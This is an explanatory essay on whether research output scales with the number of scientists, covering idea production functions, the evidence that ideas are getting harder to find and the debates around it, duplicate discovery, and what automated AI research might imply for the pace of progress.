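# Does Scientific Progress Scale with the Number of Scientists, and What Would That Mean for Superintelligence?

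## What it means for science to scale with the number of scientists

The question of whether science scales with the number of scientists is whether knowledge advances twice as fast when twice as many people do research. Economists have studied this since the early 1990s, because many of them regard new ideas as the source of long-run growth in living standards, so a theory of growth has to explain how research produces ideas. People who forecast AI development have since borrowed their models. Several AI companies aim to automate their own research, and how fast that would lead to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best human experts in virtually all intellectual work) depends in part on what a very large number of additional researchers can achieve.

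Economic growth has clearly not risen in proportion to the number of researchers. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts models in which growth speeds up as research expands. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The blogger Scott Alexander calculated what proportional scaling would have meant in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?*. The American economy grew by about 2% a year around 1930, and the research workforce has since grown about 25-fold, so growth would now be 50% a year. Someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned some $50 million by 2018. This calculation does not explain why growth failed to keep pace with the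 research workforce, and people who discuss the question often conflate different claims.

### Three claims that sound alike

One claim is that doubling the number of researchers at a single moment, with existing knowledge held fixed, would less than double the rate of progress. Such scaling is called sublinear, meaning that output grows less than in proportion to input. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing in this respect. A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least build a second copy of its factory and make twice as many goods. Two research teams can also do the same work twice, but the second copy of a paper or blueprint is worth almost nothing because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can do different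 useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

A separate claim is that each discovery makes the next one harder. If so, a field with a constant staff of a hundred would slow down as it used up the easy discoveries, even if its researchers never got in each other's way.

The claim that large organisations produce less per head than small ones is about how the same people are arranged. Suppose ten thousand chemists achieve more in a thousand small laboratories than in ten big institutes. That is a reason to prefer small laboratories, but adding a second thousand might not double the rate of discovery in chemistry, because the laboratories might all work on the same few problems.

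### The idea production function

Economists keep the first two of these effects apart with an equation known as the idea production function, which gives the speed of technological progress from the research going on now and the level technology has already reached:

**growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)**

A is the level of technology, measured in a suitable unit such as transistors per chip. Its growth rate is its percentage increase per year. S is research effort, measured as the number of working researchers, which some studies adjust for ability. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace of growth, and its value depends on the units chosen.

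The argument depends on two exponents. λ (lambda), the parallel elasticity, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by one percent, at a given moment and level of technology. If λ is 0.5, one percent more effort makes progress about half a percent faster. β (beta), the depletion exponent, describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a fixed research staff can sustain. If β is 0, past progress makes no difference, and if β is negative, discoveries make later ones easier.

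Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the equation to Charles Jones's 1995 paper and point out that older theories are special cases of it. The best known, Paul Romer's 1990 model, sets λ to 1 and β to 0. A fixed number of researchers then keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the rate, for example from 3% to 6%. Romer later abandoned this view, and in a 2018 interview he agreed with Jones that something must offset the growing number of researchers. He mentioned two candidates, the short-run difficulty of speeding up the flow of ideas and a "fishing-out effect", which correspond to a λ below 1 and a β above 0 respectively.

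When the workforce S doubles, the speed of progress rises by a factor of 2^λ.

| Parallel elasticity (λ) | Speed of progress when S doubles | Output per scientist afterwards | Speed of progress when S rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 84% of before | 178 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 71% of before | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 57% of before | 4 times |

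When λ is between 0 and 1, adding scientists raises total output but lowers output per scientist. If λ is 0.5 and a hundred researchers make 100 units of progress a year, two hundred make 141. The average drops from 1 unit to 0.71, even though the newcomers add 41 units. Reports of falling research productivity concern the average, but someone deciding whether to hire the second hundred should consider the 41 units they would add.

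It is hard to separate λ from β using the historical record alone. Suppose that over forty years a field quadruples its research effort, the level of its technology doubles, and its growth rate stays the same. The equation then requires 4^λ to equal 2^β, so β must be twice λ. λ could be 1 and β 2, which would mean that researchers work side by side without loss and the problems have become much harder. λ could also be 0.5 and β 1, or λ could be 0.2 and β 0.4, in which case the problems have become only a little harder and most of the additional effort was wasted. All three pairs fit the forty years exactly. But if the field doubled its staff tomorrow, its progress would speed up by a factor of 2, 1.41 or 1.15, depending on which pair was correct.

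The record in this example does determine the ratio of λ to β, which is one half in every case. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In steady growth it also links the two growth rates, so with an r of one half, research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats an r above 1 as the condition for runaway progress in a simple model where AI does all the research. But r alone does not determine how much a sudden increase in researchers would achieve immediately. Real data are also messier than the example. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases, no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, meaning that effort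 makes no difference. Since hardly anyone believes that, the result is a sign of how little such data can reveal.

The equation has no term for the size of organisations, because S counts researchers regardless of where they work. If research moved into large, slow institutions, θ would fall, and an analyst who assumed a constant θ would mistake the change for depletion. In 2021 Guzey, Rischel and colleagues raised this possibility as an objection to the chip result in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They supposed, purely for illustration, that ageing and bureaucracy had made it twice as hard for researchers at the big semiconductor firms to get an idea into production. That alone would account for a factor of two in the measured decline, even if the physics had become no harder.

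### What counts as progress

Everything so far takes A as given, but most of the practical difficulty is in measuring it. The number of papers tends to keep pace with the number of scientists almost automatically, since publishing is a large part of a scientist's job. Citations also increase as there are more later authors to cite earlier work. Breakthroughs are closer to what people care about, but someone has to judge them, and by that measure scaling looks very poor. Slate Star Codex imagines that the ten or so founders of experimental psychology produced ten insights that belong in a modern textbook. There are now perhaps a hundred thousand experimental psychologists, and nobody expects them to produce a hundred thousand such insights in a generation.

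Patent data are more encouraging. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on patenting by all US firms and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research input has been rising. The elasticity of patents with respect to research was flat or rising, but growth in firms' labour productivity, after allowing for growth in their patents, declined. Fort and colleagues infer that firms turn research into ideas as well as they ever did, and that productivity growth has slowed for other reasons. Their conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a patent represented about as much novelty in 2020 as in 1980. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research.

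Physical measures such as transistor density avoid this problem, but they are narrow, and they raise the problem of which researchers to count in S. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light, which has a good historical series. They gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they did not know how to build a series of the relevant research.

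The broadest measure in common use is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Because it is a remainder, it reflects much besides technology. Guzey and colleagues note that American total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Recessions might explain that fall, but they less easily explain why Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970 although real income per person had doubled. They advise never using the statistic to measure innovation. That may go too far for the very long run, where there are few alternatives, but a decade without growth in total factor productivity is weak evidence that science stalled.

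### Absolute steps and percentages

Even people who agree on what to measure can disagree about whether it is slowing down, because something that rises by the same amount every year grows by a smaller percentage each time. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, describe American total factor productivity since the Second World War this way. If its level in 1947 is set to 1, it rises by 0.025 every year. That is growth of 2.5% in the first year, 1.25% after forty years, when the level is 2, and 1% after sixty years, when the level is 2.5.

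The choice of measure changes the answer far more for computer chips. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity for chips as the percentage growth of the technology divided by the research effort that produced it, and by that definition it fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Guzey and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same chips and researchers, using the absolute number of transistors added each year instead of percentage growth, and found a 64,197-fold rise.

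Bloom and colleagues compare the level of research effort with percentage growth in technology. In *Should-Read*, a short note on a draft of their work, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) granted that progress was becoming harder by this measure, but asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?" Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, had an answer for computer chips, according to Slate Star Codex. If a new material makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension, 5% more of them fit on the chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million, so the discovery naturally produces a percentage gain. This is persuasive for that kind of discovery, but not every improvement works that way. In a hypothetical example from Guzey and colleagues, a denser wheat field attracts more pests, so each new idea adds a fixed number of bushels however high the yield already is.

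Bloom and colleagues replied to that critique. They concede that ideas have no natural unit, but they chose percentages because exponential growth has raised living standards for more than a century. If a technology advances in equal steps while research effort grows exponentially, they say, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. They are right on that narrower point. The steps in American total factor productivity also stayed about the same size while the number of researchers rose a great deal, so the step per researcher shrank. Measured in absolute steps, progress scales in proportion to researchers for transistors, where the steps grew enormously, but not for the economy as a whole.

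In the idea production function, equal steps from a constant research staff are the case in which β is 1, so DeLong's question about percentages and steps is a question about how much depletion to regard as normal. The choice of measure also affects r. Transistors per square millimetre grow twice as fast in percentage terms as transistors per millimetre, so r comes out twice as large for the same chips. The parallel elasticity does not depend on the measure. If doubling the researchers makes this year's step 1.41 times as large, it also makes this year's percentage growth 1.41 times as large, because both are measured from the same level of A. The dispute about units therefore doesn't affect estimates of what more researchers would achieve today.

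Neither yardstick is reliable over centuries. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that the equal steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, the last time after the spread of electricity.

### Why the answer matters for superintelligence

Human research staffs grow slowly. Even the 18-fold increase in chip research took four decades. An automated workforce could grow much faster, because a company that had one AI system able to do a researcher's job could run as many copies as its computers allowed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. The last column of the table shows how much the effect of such an increase depends on λ. A thousandfold increase in researchers speeds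 progress up 178 times if λ is 0.75 and about 4 times if it is 0.2, so a decade of research would take three weeks in the first case and two and a half years in the second. These figures assume that λ stays the same however large the workforce becomes, which Trammell considers implausible.

Automation would also bring more than additional copies, since Trammell expects each AI researcher to become more intelligent over time, and much more quickly than humans can. When each step of a project depends on the one before, a researcher who thinks ten times as fast can finish sooner than ten ordinary researchers, who mostly have to wait for each other. Economists' estimates of λ come from a world in which the number of researchers changed a great deal but the speed of human thought hardly changed.

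## Easy discoveries are made first

Researchers mostly work on problems they can solve with the knowledge and equipment they have, so the problems that remain are harder on average. The discovery of chemical elements is an extreme case. As Slate Star Codex recounts, one man discovered phosphorus in the seventeenth century by examining urine. To discover element 117, an international team took an unstable isotope of berkelium from Tennessee to Russia, bombarded it with a rare isotope of calcium, and had theorists around the world search the data for atoms that had lasted a few milliseconds.

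Discoveries can also make later ones easier, as the microscope did in biology, so the depletion exponent β describes a net effect.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described the depletion of easy discoveries mathematically in *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to his law of logarithmic returns, the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of all the effort spent so far, so a steady flow of them requires exponentially growing effort. Suppose a field makes ten such discoveries while its total effort rises from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years. The next ten will take another 90,000 researcher-years, and the ten after that another 900,000.

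The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had published a milder estimate in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He estimated that important discoveries doubled about every twenty years, while scientific journals and the membership of scientific institutes doubled about every fifteen. At those rates, discoveries would rise 8-fold over sixty years and membership 16-fold, halving the number of discoveries per member.

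Rescher's law follows from the idea production function if λ is 1, β is above 0 and each first-rate discovery improves a technology by a fixed percentage. The level of technology eventually grows in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative effort then brings the same percentage improvement, and so the same number of first-rate discoveries.

### Measuring research productivity

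Rescher and Price both had to decide which discoveries were important. Bloom and colleagues avoided that judgment by studying technologies whose performance can be measured. They asked whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate, as Romer's 1990 model assumes. If so, research productivity should stay the same over time.

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues had figures for research spending but not for the number of researchers in most of their cases. They therefore divided the spending by the average income of men with a university degree, which gives the number of graduates the budget could have hired. This "effective number of researchers" includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

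Dividing research spending by wages rather than consumer prices makes a large difference. Wages rise as technology advances, so a laboratory with a constant staff spends more each year even after inflation. If economists adjusted its budget only for inflation, its productivity would seem to fall even though the same staff produced the same growth.

For computer chips, the team added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They assumed that chip density grew at a constant 35% a year, which corresponds to doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which under this assumption means that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

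The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. It is 8-fold if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold on a broader measure. Intel's figures alone give 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. An earlier draft by Bloom and colleagues, from January 2017, put the increase in researchers at more than 75-fold. The figure of 18 is therefore quite uncertain, although every version shows a large decline.

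Two kinds of error could affect the result. Chip makers may have benefited from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, which would make their own research look more productive than it was. This could explain the decline only if they benefited more in the 1970s than later. More seriously, the early figures may miss research by firms that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise in research effort. The team included defunct or forgotten firms such as Fairchild to limit this error.

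### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues compared the growth in yields with two measures of research, one limited to breeding and genetic modification and the other including pesticides and other crop protection. Research productivity for corn fell 52-fold between 1969 and 2009 by the narrower measure and 12-fold by the wider one. Cotton is an exception by the wider measure, with research productivity rising about 1.7-fold.

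Output is harder to define in medicine. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States shows little trend, while research effort in the pharmaceutical industry rose 9-fold from 1970. Approvals per unit of effort had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but the decline had narrowed to 5-fold by 2014.

Since a count of drugs doesn't measure how useful each one is, the team also estimated the years of life saved from particular diseases. They multiplied the share of deaths caused by a disease, the years of life that a typical victim loses, and the percentage fall in the disease's mortality rate. They measured research effort by counting either all publications on the disease or only those reporting clinical trials. For all cancers between 1975 and 2006, years saved per publication fell by a factor of 1.2 and years saved per trial by a factor of 4.8. For heart disease between 1968 and 2011,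 they fell by factors of 5.3 and 25.

These medical figures are weaker evidence than the figures for chips. They measure effort by counting papers, so a researcher who splits one study into three papers triples the measured effort without doing any more work. Research productivity for cancer also rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it began to fall, so discoveries in some fields seem to become easier before they become harder.

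The team also examined publicly traded American companies. Among 469 firms it could follow over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, and sales growth per unit of research fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the firms. This sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but the decline was still 6-fold to 8-fold when the team relaxed that rule and included 986 firms. But sales are a poor measure of ideas, and young firms often grow faster than mature ones even if their research is no better.

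Research effort across the whole American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Growth in total factor productivity has slowed by a factor of less than two, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The measure of effort includes investment in software, books, music and films as well as research. Nintil reports that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

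### What the depletion exponent implies

Assuming λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of the technology. For chips, that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. The last column below is calculated from their estimates. It shows 2^β, the factor by which research effort must rise to keep the same percentage growth once the technology has doubled.

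| Technology | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β | Effort needed after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Listed firms' sales, three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold fall | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Whole economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold fall | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 3.8-fold fall | 3.7 | 13 times |
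| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold fall | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold fall | 4.5 | 23 times |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise | −0.9 | 0.54 times |

The crop figures include crop protection research. With breeding research alone, β is 7.2 for corn and 2.5 for cotton. Medicine has no β in the table because its output is not a percentage growth rate.

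Chips are the most famous example of falling research productivity, but only cotton shows less depletion. Each doubling of density required only about 15% more researchers than the last, but density doubled more than twenty times in the period, and these increases compounded. Bloom and colleagues think demand for better chips grew so fast that firms found it worth paying for ever more research.

For the economy, with productivity growth of about 1.5% a year, holding growth steady takes roughly 5% more research every year, or a doubling every 13 years. If effort stopped growing, progress would slow gradually. With β constant and an initial growth rate g, the equation gives a growth rate after t years of

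**g / (1 + β × g × t)**

With a constant research staff, growth in the economy's productivity would fall from 1.5% to 0.75% a year after about 20 years, by which time productivity would be 23% higher. Growth in chip density would halve after 14 years, by which time chips would be 32 times as dense. Technology would keep advancing, but its percentage growth would tend towards zero. In this sense, the subtitle of *Draft for comment*, *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, is correct.

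The estimates of β would change if λ were below 1. When the team repeated their calculations with a λ of 0.75, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year for chips and 4.1% for the economy, but rose slightly for cancer publications. The β for chips would then be 0.15. The last column of the table would hardly change, because each additional researcher would also contribute less.

### Could worse institutions explain the decline?

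Some observers blame the fall in research productivity on conditions that scientists complain about, such as grant applications, long postdoctoral contracts and cautious funders. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison suggested in 2019 that red tape and perhaps cultural change had made researchers dramatically less productive. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* also rejects the view that ideas themselves are the cause. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their markets, and that the declining share of national income the United States spends on public research may have hurt other research.

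Scott Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex that progress has been roughly constant in field after field while the number of researchers grew exponentially, and that this pattern is too widespread for institutions to be the main cause. He believes it goes back much further than modern universities. He roughly estimates that the ancient Greek world had a thousandth as many scientists as the West has now. Greek scholars still worked out the size of the Earth, Euclid's geometry and how to predict eclipses, and he doubts that modern scientists make a thousand times as many discoveries that important.

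He finds something similar outside science. There were two local marathons in 1900 and there are more than 800 now, but records have not fallen any faster. Institutional decline could explain this pattern only if it had continued since ancient Athens, all over the world, in sport and art as well as science. He also considers whether newer researchers are less able, and replies that a larger population should have produced proportionately more geniuses. In his view, people should have expected from the start that exponentially growing effort would produce constant progress.

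The argument is strong against the claim that returning to the universities of the 1930s would restore the old productivity, but it is weaker as evidence that easy discoveries are running out. Progress would also grow more slowly than the number of researchers, in every field and every century, if researchers increasingly duplicated each other's work as their numbers grew. Marathon times depend more on the limits of the human body than on a shortage of ideas, and historians remember Greek discoveries partly because they came first.

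The pattern is also too irregular to fully support the argument. Cancer research became more productive for a decade, cotton research may have done so for forty years, and estimates of β range from below zero to more than 7. Even if depletion explains most of an 18-fold decline, bad institutions could still be responsible for a factor of two, which would matter a great deal to anyone running a laboratory.

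### Counting great advances

Lists of important discoveries seem to show a far steeper decline than any of these measurements. A commenter in an online discussion reported counting the entries in four lists of significant advances in science and technology. The number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000.

A list of limited length would produce much of this result automatically. Suppose an editor has room for 500 advances and spreads them evenly over the twenty decades, 25 to each. If the number of scientists doubled every fifteen years, in line with Price's figure for institute membership, it rose about 10,000-fold in two centuries. Advances per scientist on this list would fall 10,000-fold, even if a scientist in 2000 was as productive as one in 1800. With a doubling time of twenty years, the fall would be about 1,000-fold. These figures match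 the commenter's range.

An editor could avoid the problem only by giving the 1990s thousands of times as many entries as the 1800s, which would make the list impractical. The count is therefore almost no evidence of depletion, although it does not rule depletion out. Slate Star Codex's comparison of early and modern psychologists has the same weakness, because textbooks also have limited space.

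A fairer count would set its criterion in advance and include every discovery that met it. A count of chemical elements does this, and their discovery has continued at a roughly steady pace while science grew. But elements are unusual, because heavier nuclei tend to be less stable and harder to make. Measurements such as chip density and crop yields are better evidence because they don't depend on an editor's selection.

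### Whether the case studies use one definition of an idea

Guzey and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues change their definition of an idea from case to case. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement for chips and crops, but as a number of years of life for medicine, because life expectancy has historically risen in roughly equal steps. Guzey and colleagues argue that this guarantees the conclusion. If ideas are always defined so that the historical pace of progress equals a constant flow of ideas, measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

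They show how much the definition can matter in medicine. If medical ideas raise life expectancy by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 between 1975 and 2006. If life expectancy instead grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, which they consider more reasonable because the risk of death rises steeply with age, research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2. They also dispute that progress was linear. American life expectancy rose by 0.38 years annually in the first half of the twentieth century and by 0.18 years annually after 1950.

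The inconsistency is real, but it does not favour the conclusion in medicine. When a quantity rises in equal steps, its percentage growth falls, so counting steps shows a smaller decline in productivity than using percentages would. Bloom and colleagues therefore call their plain count of new drugs conservative. Measured productivity also depends on how fast output grows, as well as on the number of researchers, except for chips, where the team assumed a constant growth rate. For corn, research effort rose 5.3-fold, but productivity fell 12-fold because growth in yields also slowed by more than half.

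Guzey and colleagues say that crop yields grew linearly and that Bloom and colleagues should have measured that growth in absolute steps. Yields only about doubled, so measuring them this way changes the result by a factor of about two at most. The 12-fold decline for corn becomes roughly 6-fold, and the declines for soybeans and wheat become roughly 3-fold and 2-fold. The objection is decisive only for chips, where using absolute steps turns the decline into an enormous rise.

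### Whether patents measure ideas

Patents offer a way to count ideas without choosing a unit of improvement. As already described, Fort and colleagues find that American firms now obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to, while their growth after allowing for patents has declined. At first sight this contradicts Bloom and colleagues, but the two results fit together once research productivity is split into two factors:

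**growth / research effort = (patents / research effort) × (growth / patents)**

Bloom and colleagues find that the left side has fallen. If the first factor on the right has risen, growth per patent must have fallen by even more. Firms may have as many good ideas as ever, but competitors, customers or regulators may now prevent those ideas from raising productivity as much. Or the typical patent may now contain a smaller idea, which would mean that ideas of a given size have become harder to find.

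Fort and colleagues have some evidence against the second reading. Firms whose patents grow faster also see faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship has been fairly steady for four decades. If patents had become worthless, it should have weakened. But it could have stayed steady even if patents had become less novel in all firms. Suppose the novelty in each patent shrinks at the same rate in every firm, and that this rate has gradually increased. Firms with many new patents would still outgrow firms with few by the same margin. Only the average growth of firms after allowing for patents would fall, which is the decline Fort and colleagues report.

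Other evidence shows that patents measure something of value. Bloom and colleagues cite studies in which a firm's stock market value rises when it is announced that the firm has received a patent, and others in which patents are followed by growth in sales and employment. But a patent can be valuable to its owner because it keeps competitors out, and a firm can split one invention across several applications. The trend also depends on the period and the measure. Earlier studies, which Zvi Griliches summarised in 1994, had explored a decline in patents per dollar of research. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity and notes that they do not move together.

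The chip data are the best evidence that slower growth from the same ideas is not the full explanation. Transistor density is a technical achievement regardless of what customers or competitors do with the chips, so an obstacle between invention and economic growth cannot explain why each additional percent of density came to require 18 times as much research.

### More products, with the same research on each

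Another objection is that, even if the figures for research effort are right, economists should compare growth with the number of researchers per product, not the total number of researchers. In a larger economy, researchers work on more kinds of products. Suppose a hundred researchers work on ten products, and later a thousand work on a hundred. Each product still has ten researchers and may improve as fast as before. Total research would then have risen tenfold without changing growth, even though no problem had become harder.

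Economists call theories of this kind second-wave endogenous growth models. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Philip Trammell explains why the number of products would keep pace with the population. An inventor needs a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of an invention, and a new product provides one. The extra variety benefits consumers, but it does not make existing products improve faster.

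Bloom and colleagues chose their case studies largely to test this theory. If it were right, research effort and research productivity should both be stable for any single product. Instead, effort on chips and on several crops rose many times over without faster improvement. Bloom and colleagues also considered an economy that grows only by inventing new products. Its research productivity would be that of the economy as a whole, which has fallen 41-fold.

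Trammell does not think this settled the debate. He cites Aghion and colleagues (2025), who point out that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. A study that followed one product for forty years would then show depletion, even though the economy keeps avoiding it by switching products. Guzey and colleagues make a similar point about computing, where someone studying mechanical gears, electrical relays or vacuum tubes could not have foreseen the transistor.

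Bloom and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their argument. Research on new products could be as productive as ever if the number of people doing it had stayed constant and all the additional researchers had worked on improving existing products. They think this is unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number of people researching new products would stay constant as the population grows.

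Trammell found a separate problem with the variety models while working out what they imply for automated research. The models assume that large quantities of old products can make up for the absence of new ones, because otherwise an economy with a fixed range of products could not keep growing steadily. They also assume that a product improves faster when more researchers work on it. Together, these assumptions imply that a country could grow much faster by closing most product lines and moving their researchers to the rest. Taken literally, nearly all of these models imply that a country could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. Even with realistic delays, they imply that the policy would be enormously profitable, yet no country or firm appears to have discovered it.

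Only Alwyn Young's 1998 model, the earliest of the group, does not lead to this conclusion. Young assumes that research on a single product has severely diminishing returns, so additional researchers are useful mainly when there are new products for them to work on. Trammell finds this assumption fairly plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. His best guess is that depletion accounts for most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per unit of research effort.

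## Scientists working at the same time overlap

Depletion probably explains most of the long decline in research productivity, but duplicated work could explain some of the rest. Economists call this loss the duplication effect, or "stepping on toes".

Making the same discovery a second time adds almost nothing, so progress depends on the number of different useful results. Two simple models show how slowly that number can grow as researchers are added.

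### Choosing problems at random

Suppose that M problems are open, and that each of N scientists picks one at random and solves it, without knowing what the others have picked. The probability that a particular scientist misses a particular problem is 1 − 1/M, so the probability that all N miss it is (1 − 1/M)^N. On average, the number of distinct problems they solve is

**M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)**

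With 100 open problems, the formula gives these results.

| Scientists | Distinct problems solved | Effect of doubling the scientists | λ for that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 1.90 times | 0.93 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 1.60 times | 0.68 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.37 times | 0.45 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 1.13 times | 0.18 |

Ten additional scientists nearly double the output of the first ten, because they rarely pick a problem that someone else has picked. The first hundred scientists solve about 63 distinct problems. A second hundred would also solve about 63, but only 23 of those would be new, because the first hundred have already solved the rest. In general, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 1 plus the share of problems that nobody had picked. In this model, the parallel elasticity λ therefore falls from close to 1 when scientists are scarce toward 0 as their number grows.

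Real scientists can avoid problems that they know others are working on, but many of them are also drawn to the same promising problems. Suppose each scientist has a 50% chance of picking one of ten fashionable problems and a 50% chance of picking one of the other ninety. A hundred scientists then solve only 48 problems, instead of the 63 they would solve by choosing at random. Doubling their number raises the total to 70, a gain of 46%, compared with 37% under random choice, because the first hundred left so many unfashionable problems unsolved. Crowding therefore reduces what a given number of scientists achieve, but it does not always reduce λ.

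Output can also grow more slowly than the number of scientists when no work is duplicated. If the hundred best problems are worth 10 units each and the next hundred are worth 4 each, a second hundred scientists working on the second set will add only 40% to output.

### Keeping only the best attempt

In some research, such as designing a battery or an algorithm, many teams attempt the same thing and everyone then adopts the best result. If the quality of the attempts is normally distributed, the best of N independent attempts exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations.

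The formula follows from the normal distribution, in which the probability that an attempt lies more than z standard deviations above the average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The best of N attempts should lie near the level that only one attempt in N exceeds. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N).

The formula gives somewhat too high a value for realistic numbers of attempts. The exact average for the best of ten attempts is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.5 for a hundred, 2.7 for two hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. Doubling the number of teams from one hundred to two hundred therefore increases the best attempt's lead over the average by only about 9%. Results from some experiments with AI agents have also fitted this law.

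When only the best attempt counts, λ is higher if exceptional results are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the probability of a result at least x times as good as some baseline falls as 1/x². The quality of the best of N attempts then grows roughly as √N, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

### How often scientists make the same discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton collected cases, which he called "multiples", in which several scientists independently made the same discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Some rediscoveries happen much later. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown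 after his death until other scientists made them again. It also quotes Merton's bolder hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once need special explanation.

Merton collected 264 cases of duplicate discovery, and Dean Keith Simonton later collected 1,434. These lists can't show how often duplication happens, because nobody listed the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looks for studies that cover whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had published their result first at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Clancy estimates 2% to 3% for other samples of scientific papers too. He uses official disputes over who invented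 something first to estimate that at most 0.02% of successful American patent applications involved simultaneous invention.

These rates are hard to reconcile with Merton's bolder hypothesis. Clancy calculates that if other scientists had a constant 2% to 3% chance each year of publishing an abandoned idea, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that it was still unpublished after twenty years. He notes that the calculation treats all ideas alike, whereas scientists rediscover important ideas more often than ordinary ones.

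The First World War delayed journals from enemy countries by more than a year and largely ended conferences between the two sides. Clancy reports a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger which found that the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. This is some evidence that scientists were not all about to make the same discoveries, because the papers should then have stayed similar. Scientists who cannot communicate may unknowingly duplicate each other's work, but they also drift towards different questions.

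Duplicate discoveries are unevenly distributed across problems. If scientists chose independently and all problems were equally attractive, the number of discoverers per problem would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are extremely rare. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this using citations. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had displaced earlier work and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier paper. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. A few groups were far larger than expected under a Poisson distribution, and the same was true of Merton's and Simonton's lists. This is evidence against purely random choice and suggests that some problems attract unusually many scientists. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same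 discovery, so the citation data show overlap in a looser sense than Merton's.

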